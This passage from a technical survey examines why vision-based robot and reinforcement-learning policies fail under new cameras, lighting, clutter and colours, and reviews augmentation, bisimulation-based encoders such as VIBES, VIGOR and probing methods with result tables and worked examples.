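Tsagkas and colleagues' explanation is that the policy learned to link positions in the image to arm movements, and that this link holds only for the camera view used in training. Suppose each patch of the heat map covers 5 cm of the table in that view. An object two patches to the right of centre is 10 cm to the right. If the camera turns so that the same object appears four patches to the right, the policy reaches 20 cm to the right and misses by 10 cm.

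Under the training camera, an object's position in the image and its position on the table are interchangeable, like the two equal numbers in the earlier cart example, so the training data did not favor using one over the other. The policy's failure suggests that it encodes position relative to the image, although Tsagkas and colleagues did not test this directly. A direct test could shift only the heat map and measure whether the arm's movements shift with it. Tsagkas and colleagues propose using depth measurements and the camera's known position to convert the heat map into three-dimensional coordinates.

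OTTER, an earlier model, is a useful comparison because Tsagkas and colleagues retrained it with the same kind of image-and-text network, but it doesn't use a heat map.

| Model | Lighting | Background | Noise | Camera | Average, weighted by variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w²VLA | 87.0 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 9.8 | 64.6 |
| OTTER | 70.8 | 68.6 | 60.4 | 49.1 | 60.9 |

w²VLA has a slightly higher average than OTTER, although OTTER is five times as likely to succeed when the camera moves. w²VLA has almost no loss in three groups and fails almost completely in the fourth, so its average of 64.6% could be mistaken for moderate losses in all four.

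The views from the moved cameras do contain useful information. A version of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues trained on altered scenes scored 92.8% in the camera group, though that model also had a wrist camera.

### New starting poses and new cameras

A high score for new starting poses doesn't imply a high score for new cameras, or vice versa. ΔWAM succeeded in 96.2% of attempts with new starting poses, 2.0 points below its score on the original tasks. It succeeded in 60.9% of attempts with new cameras and, if the published layout score is correct, 58.4% with new layouts.

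Other results in the same paper show this pattern and don't depend on the doubtful layout score. X-VLA succeeded with 89.7% of new starting poses but only 23.4% of new cameras, while π0-fast succeeded with 21.6% of starting poses and 65.1% of cameras. Across the 15 sets of scores compared, the correlation between the two groups is only about 0.3.

RoboTwin 2.0-Plus applies the same seven kinds of change to two-armed tasks. On this benchmark, ΔWAM's success rate was 81.4% with altered starting poses, 19.1% with altered cameras and 91.3% with altered layouts. A model's weakness with new layouts on one benchmark may therefore not carry over to another.

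When the arm starts in a new pose, each point on the table still appears in its usual place in the camera image, but the robot has to reach the object from an unfamiliar position. Moving the camera does not change the arm's starting pose or the correct movements, but it changes how those movements correspond to the image. Some new starting poses may also resemble positions the arm passed through during the original demonstrations, whereas none of those demonstrations were recorded from the new camera position.

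A robot may face a visual and a physical change at once. When Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57.3% of attempts with a moved camera, 39.1% with a new starting pose and 19.1% with both.

### Moved objects and clutter

The layout group includes some variants in which the target object has been moved and others with extra objects, chosen from a set of 416. When Fei and colleagues tested these changes separately, the success rates of five models, including π0 and RIPT-VLA, fell slightly with extra objects but much more when the target had been moved.

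LIBERO-Plus concludes that the models had memorised positions instead of learning to recognise the objects. But a moved object also requires new movements, so a model could locate it correctly and still fail to reach it. The results for w²VLA support this possibility. The simulator gave it the positions of the relocated objects, yet layout changes still lowered its score by 21.3 points. Tsagkas and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's limited ability to adapt its movements, although clutter may have contributed.

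Extra objects can also cause failures in different ways. In one of Fei and colleagues' examples, the model mistook a nearby object for the plate, which is an error of perception. In another, an object blocked the arm's old path, and the arm hit it after not turning far enough. Both count simply as failures in the layout score.

Fei and colleagues made training data with a procedure that could also help to separate these cases. They replayed recorded actions in scenes with extra objects and kept only the successful runs. Doing the same for the test variants would identify clutter that leaves the original path usable. A model that failed in those scenes would have responded badly to the new images, but a failure in the remaining scenes could also mean that it couldn't find a new path.

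Clutter can lower a robot's success rate even when it neither blocks the target nor is mistaken for it. When Tsagkas and colleagues added three to five objects to a scene with a real robot arm controlled by w²VLA, the robot's rate of successful interaction with the target fell from 100% to 66.7%. The robot still aimed for the right object and performed the right skill, but its movements were less precise, and it sometimes closed its gripper in mid-air. The heat maps still marked the target clearly, so the rest of the visual input may have caused the errors.

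### Colours that identify the goal

Some LIBERO instructions use colour to tell objects apart. In one task, the robot must put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow and white mug on the right plate. LIBERO-Plus includes coloured lights, which can change the scene's appearance and also make it harder to identify the mug named in the instruction.

Suppose the light is pure red. If white reflects red, green and blue equally (1, 1, 1) and yellow reflects only red and green (1, 1, 0), both surfaces appear as (1, 0, 0). Unless the mugs differ in shape, even a perfect policy would have to guess which is which. The states and rewards still match in a replay, but the image no longer contains the information the robot needs. With a weaker tint, the mugs would still look different, so a failure could be due to the model.

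LIBERO-Plus doesn't report these tasks separately, so its lighting scores don't show how often this happens. A fairer test would check that the named colours remain distinguishable in every image.

Rewording an instruction can also make a model fail. In one language variant, the instruction described the target as a dark-coloured dish, and the model went for the cookies instead. It may have misunderstood the phrase or failed to match it to the right object, so this failure doesn't show whether the problem lay in vision or language.

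### Visual, semantic and behavioural changes

Gao and colleagues' taxonomy classifies these mixed cases by what a change affects, rather than by which part of the environment the experimenter changed. A change is visual if it affects the first images, semantic if it affects the instruction, and behavioural if it affects an expert's actions. These labels form seven combinations, which the taxonomy divides into 22 axes.

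| Change | Labels | Axis |
|---|---|---|
| New camera position | Visual | Viewpoint |
| Clutter that doesn't affect the task | Visual | Visual scene |
| Clutter in the arm's path | Visual and behavioural | Interacting scene |
| Target in a new place | Visual and behavioural | Object poses |
| New object colour that the instruction doesn't mention | Visual | Visual task object |
| New object colour, with the instruction updated to name it | Visual and semantic | New object property |

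This scheme is practical for real robots because it doesn't require restoring an exact state. It also treats the instruction as a separate category and distinguishes harmless clutter from obstacles, whereas LIBERO-Plus groups the two together.

The two approaches can disagree about individual scenes. If a mug stands 3 cm from the arm's usual path and the old movements still succeed, the replay check finds only a change in the image. But a careful expert might steer further away from the mug, which would make the change behavioural in Gao and colleagues' sense. The definition of a visual change also covers only changes to the first image, so a lamp that switches on halfway through an episode would not count as a visual change.

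The broad categories don't solve the problem of averaging either. New lighting and a new camera are both purely visual changes, so a single score for that category would still hide w²VLA's failure, which appears only in separate scores for the narrower axes.

Gao and colleagues tested whether their categories group similar abilities by measuring how closely models' scores on different axes were correlated. The average correlation was 0.84 among visual axes, 0.87 among axes that were both semantic and behavioural, 0.36 among axes that were both visual and behavioural, and −0.07 among semantic axes. Between axes in different categories, it was 0.02. The visual category therefore grouped similar abilities in these tests, but the semantic category did not. The figures are imprecise because they come from only a few models, and a model can do well on some visual changes and fail badly on another,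 as w²VLA did.

They argue that the seven broad combinations are complete, but they describe the 22 axes as empirically derived and expect others to revise them. The choice of axes therefore depends partly on which problems researchers have already noticed. They also left some axes untested in their robot trials, including the one for objects whose new colour appears in the instruction.

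## Training agents to ignore irrelevant pixels

Researchers can use a training method to test whether an agent's representation causes it to generalise poorly. Suppose an agent fails whenever the background changes. If researchers retrain it with a method that removes the background's influence on the representation, and the generalisation gap closes, that influence probably caused the failure. But most methods change several things at once, so the best evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers leave out one part of a method and train again.

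### Editing the training images

Image augmentation means training on edited copies of the agent's images. For an agent that learns from stored experience, it works like this:

1. Take a batch of stored steps, each with an image, an action, a reward and the next image.
2. Edit the images at random, for instance by shifting them a few pixels, changing their colours or blending them with unrelated photographs.
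3. Keep the original actions and rewards.
4. Train the network on the edited images, often alongside the originals.

Step 3 builds in the assumption that the edits don't affect the task. The network must give the same output for many versions of one scene, so its output can't depend on anything the edits change.

The earlier cart example shows the effect. In training, both of the agent's inputs equalled the cart's position s, so every split of the weight between them worked. Now add random noise n, with mean 0 and variance σ², to the second input. The action becomes

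−[αs + (1 − α)(s + n)] = −s − (1 − α)n

which misses the ideal action by an average squared error of (1 − α)²σ². Only α = 1 removes this error, so training now favours the policy that ignores the second input. That policy also works in the test level, where the second input has the wrong sign, even though the noise looked nothing like a change of sign. But the noise did have to disturb the right input. Noise on an unrelated third input would have left α undetermined, and noise on the first would have pushed α to 0, the worst policy in the test.

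Augmentation of real images has similar limits. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on images blended with unrelated photographs. The agents coped well with new appearances but still struggled with unseen camera rotations. Blending changes textures and colours but leaves every object in the same place in the image, so the agent gets no practice with new viewpoints. The type of edit mattered less, as agents on three tasks also did well when random filters or the removal of some spatial frequencies replaced the photographs, although the photographs worked better than the filters.

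### When augmentation disrupts learning

Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *DeGuV*, describe why augmentation can destabilise agents that learn values. Such an agent estimates Q(s, a), the return it can expect after taking action a in state s, by reducing the Bellman residual:

R = r + γ max Q_target(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and Q_target is a slowly updated copy of the same network. In image classification, editing an image leaves its label unchanged, but in value learning part of the label comes from the network's own estimates. Suppose the reward is 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the best next action is worth 10, so the target should be 9. If edits to the next image make the copy's estimate vary between 6 and 14, the target varies between 5.4 and 12.6, although the task hasn't changed. These errors then spread to earlier states, because their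 targets are computed from the estimates for later states.

Augmentation also makes the images more varied, which gives the network more to learn. Pham and colleagues deal with both problems. They train on a weighted sum of the squared residuals for clean and edited images, and block some of the gradients from the edited ones, a technique taken from SVEA. They also add a depth camera, whose image stays the same when colours change. A small network converts the depth image into a mask that sets irrelevant colour pixels to zero.

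Park and colleagues measured how much the choice of image edits matters. Their agent learns a model of the task and uses it to plan several steps ahead, so an error in reading one image carries forward into its predictions. "Light" edits shift the image slightly, and "strong" edits blend it with a photograph. The table gives the return under unfamiliar visual conditions as a percentage of the full method's return, averaged over two DeepMind Control tasks and two simulated robot-arm tasks from Robosuite.

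| Edits in training | DeepMind Control | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Light edits only | 83% | 47% |
| Strong edits only | 48% | 62% |
| Both edits on every image | 62% | 79% |
| Light edits on half the batch, both on the other half | 100% | 100% |

Applying strong edits to every image halved the return in the DeepMind Control tasks. In the Robosuite tasks, where the visual changes were more severe, agents trained with only light edits did worst. Editing half the images lightly and half strongly worked best in both sets of tasks, probably because the lightly edited images gave the agent a stable basis for learning and the strongly edited ones added variety.

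### New backgrounds for robots that imitate

Heavy augmentation can also harm policies trained by imitation, which have no value targets, so unstable value targets can't be the only reason for the harm. In *RoboAug*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of edited copies of each demonstration in a bowl-stacking task. Success improved considerably with three to eight copies but fell quickly beyond 15. They attribute the fall to the network's limited capacity.

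Their method edits only the surroundings:

1. A person draws boxes around the relevant objects in one image per task.
2. Existing vision models find the same objects in the other demonstrations and trace their outlines in every frame.
3. An image generator produces a new background, and software pastes the original robot and objects on top.
4. During training, an additional contrastive loss pulls together the representations of the same object in different images and pushes apart those of different objects.

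Wang and colleagues trained policies on LIBERO's ten Object tasks and tested them on three kinds of change from LIBERO-Plus. RoboEngine-G is an earlier method that also generates backgrounds.

| Training | Background | Distractors | Lighting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 74.5% | 86.0% | 78.9% | 79.8% |
| RoboEngine-G | 80.6% | 94.2% | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| RoboAug | 91.3% | 99.0% | 89.6% | 93.3% |

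These averages are not comparable with the LIBERO-Plus totals reported earlier, because they cover only one suite and leave out new cameras and starting poses, the changes that harmed most models the most. Success under new lighting rose by 10.7 points even though the method never edits the lighting. New lighting changes how the whole table and room look, so a policy that has learned to ignore its surroundings may be less affected.

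The 93.3% reflects both the new backgrounds and the contrastive loss. Wang and colleagues tested them separately and together on two real-robot tasks with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting and distractors. Success was 15% with neither, 33% with the loss alone, 55% with the backgrounds alone and 68% with both. Each figure comes from 40 trials. The backgrounds clearly helped, but the difference between 55% and 68% is only about five successes and could be due to chance. In another comparison, the loss raised average success for all five training sets, including from 13% to 21% for the one without augmentation, so making the representation of each object more consistent probably helps.

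But some of the benefit credited to consistent representations may depend on the method's attention layer, which strengthens some regions of the image and weakens others. Without this layer, the full method's success rate fell from 68% to 15%, well below the 55% achieved with new backgrounds but without the loss.

### Observations that lead to the same future

Augmentation requires someone to decide which edits are harmless, whereas bisimulation defines irrelevance using the task's rewards and transitions. Two observations are equivalent if every action gives the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to equivalent observations.

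This definition is very strict, because even a tiny difference in reward makes two observations count as different. Mahajan and Zhang therefore use a distance that shows how different they are:

d(s₁, s₂) = max over actions a of [(1 − c) × |r(s₁, a) − r(s₂, a)| + c × W₁(P(s₁, a), P(s₂, a); d)]

The number c (0 ≤ c < 1) sets how much the future counts. P(s, a) is the distribution of next states. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If each action has only one possible outcome, W₁ is the distance d between the two next states.

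Suppose the cube is one push from the mark in state A and two pushes away in state B, and the agent can push or wait. Pushing the cube onto the mark gives a reward of 1 and leads to a finished state F, where every reward is 0 and nothing changes. Let c = 0.5.

State A in front of a red wall and state A in front of a blue wall have the same rewards, so only the next states can contribute to the distance between them.

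- The two finished states each lead only back to themselves, so the distance between them must equal half of itself. It is therefore 0.
- A push leads to these finished states, so it contributes 0.5 × 0 = 0.
- Waiting leaves the cube where it is, so it contributes half of the distance between the two versions of A.

The distance between the two versions of A is the larger of 0 and half of itself, so it is also 0.

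Now compare the different states A and B. This calculation first needs the distance between A and F:

d(A, F) = 0.5 × |1 − 0| + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

This value comes from pushing, since waiting gives only half of d(A, F). A push takes the cube from A to F and from B to A, so

d(A, B) = 0.5 × |1 − 0| + 0.5 × d(F, A) = 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75

Again, waiting gives a smaller value. An encoder that reproduces these distances gives A the same representation in front of either wall and gives B a different one.

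Mahajan and Zhang trained an encoder this way, using a simulator that can draw one state from two camera angles. Their loss requires the representation to preserve distances between states, both within each view and across views, and to place the two views of one state at distance zero. They tested the method on simulated bodies, with the camera turned up to 45° to either side and spheres bouncing around the scene. In one test, the agents trained on angles up to about 34° and then had to walk with the camera at 45°. Agents using the method did better than an agent that learned by reconstructing its images.

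Performance fell slightly in the ablation that removed only the rule that two views of one state must have matching representations, perhaps because the distances across views imply nearly the same thing. It fell considerably in the ablation that removed every term linking the views. Aligning the views therefore mattered, at least for an agent that also receives the camera angle as an input.

### Reconstructing the image

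Many agents learn a representation from which a second network can redraw the image. Dreamer, a widely used family of agents, trains a model of the environment this way. Reconstruction doesn't require a reward, but it penalises errors in every pixel, whether or not that pixel matters to the task. If a cube covers 1% of the image, a representation can reproduce the other 99% perfectly and still be useless for pushing the cube. A detailed video behind the robot makes this worse because it gives the network more to store.

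Freed and colleagues replace reconstruction with an approach based on bisimulation. Their method, VIBES, compresses the agent's history into a vector z of 50 numbers and maximises

sum over t of [log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log q(zₜ | full history) + log p(rₜ | zₜ, aₜ)]

The last term trains the representation z to predict the reward. The first two compare predictions of the next representation. The model p uses only the current representation and action, while an "adversary" q uses the whole history of images and actions. If q predicts better, z has lost information that helps predict the future, and training changes the encoder to keep it.

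An encoder that stored the entire history would also satisfy this objective. VIBES pushes the encoder to discard the background by limiting how much information the vectors can hold. It fixes the length of the average vector at 1 and adds a small amount of noise, so fine distinctions between vectors are lost.

Freed and colleagues prove that if the representation can retain everything needed to predict rewards and later representations, the best solution groups histories by bisimulation. In any non-trivial task, the added noise makes it impossible to retain all of this information. A weaker theorem covers the method they use and shows that the objective measures how much of the information is missing.

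### Scores on the Distracting Control Suite

Freed and colleagues used the suite's easy level, with colours, camera and background all changing over time. Each agent trained for 500,000 simulator steps with four videos and was tested with four new ones, though it had already practised with the same kinds of distraction. The table gives the average score for each task. VIBES had five training runs per task.

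| Method | Mean | Cup | Pole | Cheetah | Finger | Arm | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 844 | 696 | 489 | 670 | 930 | 574 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 593 | 658 | 436 | 469 | 925 | 556 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction | 417 | 144 | 543 | 469 | 347 | 360 | 639 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 591 | 651 | 454 | 688 | 598 | 611 |
| CoRe | 586 | 798 | 499 | 423 | 713 | 340 | 744 |
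| CURL | 391 | 102 | 432 | 233 | 648 | 253 | 678 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 103 | 339 | 309 | 33 | 332 | 547 |
| RSAC | 275 | 181 | 465 | 292 | 86 | 145 | 482 |
| SAR | 173 | 286 | 351 | 240 | 14 | 108 | 36 |
| DBC | 68 | 99 | 119 | 62 | 10 | 89 | 29 |

Replacing reconstruction with the prediction of rewards and later representations raised the mean score from 417 to 606, and adding the adversary raised it by another 95 points. This supports the argument that reconstruction wastes capacity, but the effect varied by task. The cheetah's score hardly changed, and the walker scored slightly higher with reconstruction, although the difference could be due to chance. Freed and colleagues do not establish why reconstruction remains competitive in some tasks.

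VIBES leads HRSSM, the next-best earlier method, by 102 points. More than half of that lead comes from the arm task, the only one in which the difference between the two was statistically significant. The arm has to reach a target that appears in a random place. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods neglect the target because they concentrate on what the agent can control, and the agent's actions never move the target. A method trained to predict reward has to represent the target. On the walker task, CoRe and CURL both did significantly better than VIBES.

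DBC, an earlier method also based on bisimulation, had the lowest score of all, so the principle alone doesn't guarantee a good score. DBC's calculation requires the bisimulation distance between predicted next states, but DBC uses ordinary straight-line distance instead. Freed and colleagues blame this substitution for its weakness.

### Methods trained on clean images

VIBES is trained with distractions, whereas Park and colleagues' method, VIGOR, is trained without them. VIGOR adds two losses to TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model. The prediction loss trains the model to predict, from a batch that includes strongly edited images, the representations of the lightly edited images that followed. The encoder loss trains the encoder to give the same frame a similar representation under light and strong edits.

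Park and colleagues tested six DeepMind Control tasks and four Robosuite tasks under seven kinds of visual change, with ten training runs for each method. The table shows mean returns. SRM was the best of the eight earlier methods.

| Method | DeepMind Control | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | 777.6 | 131.8 |
| SRM | 752.0 | 91.8 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599.1 | 40.2 |
| DreamerV3 | 635.3 | 64.3 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR's changes | 767.8 | 98.1 |

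These scores can't be compared with those for VIBES, because the tests and training conditions differ. VIGOR's lead in Robosuite is 44% by the mean but 16% when the top and bottom quarters of the results are left out, so a minority of high scores produces much of the lead.

Park and colleagues then removed the losses, again using two tasks from each benchmark. The agent kept 88% of its Robosuite return without the encoder loss, 46% without the prediction loss and 33% without either. Matching single-frame representations alone was therefore much less effective than also keeping the predictions stable. However, the prediction loss also trains the encoder, so the experiment doesn't show that the encoder's invariance was unimportant.

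Zelezetsky and colleagues had found that new visuals shift a trained encoder's output mostly along directions in which it already varied during training. Their method, latent space perturbation, adds random noise along those directions so that the part of the network that chooses actions learns to tolerate such shifts. The noise is proportional to the output's usual variation in each direction. At a strength of 0.9, for example, a direction with a standard deviation of 10 receives noise with a standard deviation of 9.

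In Zelezetsky and colleagues' platform game, their method raised the best average return by up to 20% compared with PPO. In each of five Procgen games, it improved the final reward and reduced the generalisation gap, although another method was clearly better in one. In a Robosuite door task, average reward was about 20, compared with 13 for SAC alone. The researchers tuned the noise strength and schedule for each game, so the method may do slightly worse in a new task without this tuning.

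Adding equal noise in every direction made the agent perform worse than adding none, which suggests that the choice of directions matters. The chosen directions also carry information about the game, so too much noise can hide the state. In the platform game, performance peaked at a noise strength of about 0.9. The advantage of adding noise in the chosen directions shrank when the test inverted the colours or combined several visual changes, the two cases that had produced variation in new directions.

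### Finding the failure inside the network

A high score under new visuals can come from an invariant encoder, or from an action head (the layers that turn the representation into an action) that still works when the representation shifts. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, the cube's position and the brightness of the background. This encoder isn't invariant, but the policy is if the head gives brightness a weight of zero. An encoder that outputs only position would lead to the same actions. By the theorem about induced state policies, the two agents would earn the same return under every rendering, so their scores couldn't show which one has the invariant encoder.

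One check is to compare an encoder's representations of the same state under two renderings. The distance between them can be judged against, for example, the typical distance between representations of different states. If a new background moves the representation by 2 units and different states are usually 10 units apart, the background has a modest effect. An encoder that gives every image the same output would show a distance of zero between renderings, so the check must also confirm that different states have distinct representations.

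Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on the arm task using ten recorded runs, each shown over ten different background videos. Its representations differed between runs but barely changed when only the video changed. Park and colleagues found that VIGOR's representations stayed close together under new background colours, while TD-MPC2's scattered. Both groups relied on two-dimensional maps of the representations, which can distort distances.

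Freed and colleagues tested more precisely whether encoders ignore the background in Realistic ManiSkill, where a simulated robot arm works in front of one of 88 indoor scenes. For each image, they found the five most similar representations from other episodes and calculated what share came from the same scene. An encoder that ignored the scene would score about 1%.

| Agent | Trained parameters | Return, lifting a cube | Return, turning a tap | Same-scene neighbours, cube task |
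|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 | 757 | 8% |
| DreamerV3, larger | 10.5 million | 607 | 851 | 41% |
| DreamerV3, smaller | 0.7 million | 435 | 105 | Not reported |

The larger DreamerV3 did at least as well as VIBES, although its representation depended much more on the background, so an agent can score well without an invariant encoder. The smaller DreamerV3 did badly, which is consistent with the idea that reconstruction needs spare capacity. The training and test scenes came from the same set of 88, so DreamerV3 may have learned to handle each one separately. It also had about twice as much experience of the environment as VIBES. The two agents might perform differently on new scenes, which this experiment did not include.

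Researchers can also check the representation by training a small network, called a probe, to predict the true state from it. If a probe trained on the original images still predicts the cube's position correctly from the new ones, the encoder has kept that information in the same form. If it fails, they can train a second probe on the new images to see whether the representation still contains the position in another form.

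Researchers can also retrain only one part of the agent. If performance fully recovers when they freeze the encoder and retrain the head on the new images, the encoder had kept enough information. Retraining the encoder with the head frozen is less informative, because a flexible encoder can learn to convert the new images into inputs the old head can use. The table gives the expected results for three possible causes of failure.

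| Cause of failure | Original probe on new images | New probe on new images | Retraining only the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder has lost the cube's position | Fails | Fails | Helps little |
| The position is there in another form | Fails | Works | Restores performance |
| The position is intact, but other shifts confuse the head | Works | Works | Restores performance |

A probe can fail on a representation that contains everything the agent needs. In the arm task, VIBES placed scenes close together when the arm and the target had rotated by the same angle, because the same movements solve both scenes. A probe might then fail to recover the arm's absolute angle, which the agent doesn't need. A probe can also recover information that the policy never uses.

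Latent space perturbation adds noise after the encoder, but if the encoder trains together with the head, both can adapt to the noise. Comparing representations with and without the method, or adding the noise while the encoder is frozen, would show how much of the improvement comes from the head.

### When the goal has a colour

Ignoring colour helps when a red cube turns blue and the task stays the same. It does harm when colour identifies the goal. Suppose a red cube and a blue cube of the same shape lie on the table, the instruction is "push the red cube", and each cube is equally likely to be on the left. A completely colour-blind encoder gives both arrangements the same representation. If the agent chooses the left cube with probability p, its chance of success is

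0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5

whatever the value of p. With three cubes, it would be one third. No change to the head can help, because the encoder has already discarded the answer.

Augmentation can teach the encoder to discard colour the task depends on if it recolours the cubes but keeps the recorded action and instruction. Some training examples then show the robot pushing a blue cube in response to "push the red cube". Bisimulation avoids this problem as long as its reward depends on the instruction. Suppose the correct choice earns 1 and ends the episode. Choosing the left cube then earns 1 when the red cube is on the left and 0 when it is on the right. With c = 0.5, the bisimulation distance between these two arrangements is 0.5, so the encoder has to keep colour to tell them apart.

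RoboAug leaves the pixels of relevant objects unchanged, which preserves their colour. In one of its real-robot tasks, the robot must pick up a yellow button when a red one is also present. With new backgrounds, lighting and distractors, success was 22% without augmentation and 68% with RoboAug. Becoming less sensitive to the background evidently didn't stop the robot from using colour to choose the button. In KAGE-Bench, by contrast, the coloured patches could cover any part of the image, and agents trained with them did worse when the platforms turned red.

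A representation can also prove too invariant if the task changes later. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that VIBES keeps only what matters for one reward, so it has to learn a new representation when the reward changes. For example, a robot that has learned to push any cube to the mark may have discarded the colour information it would later need to fetch the red one. Large models that learn from video without rewards keep more of this information, but they need much bigger networks and datasets.
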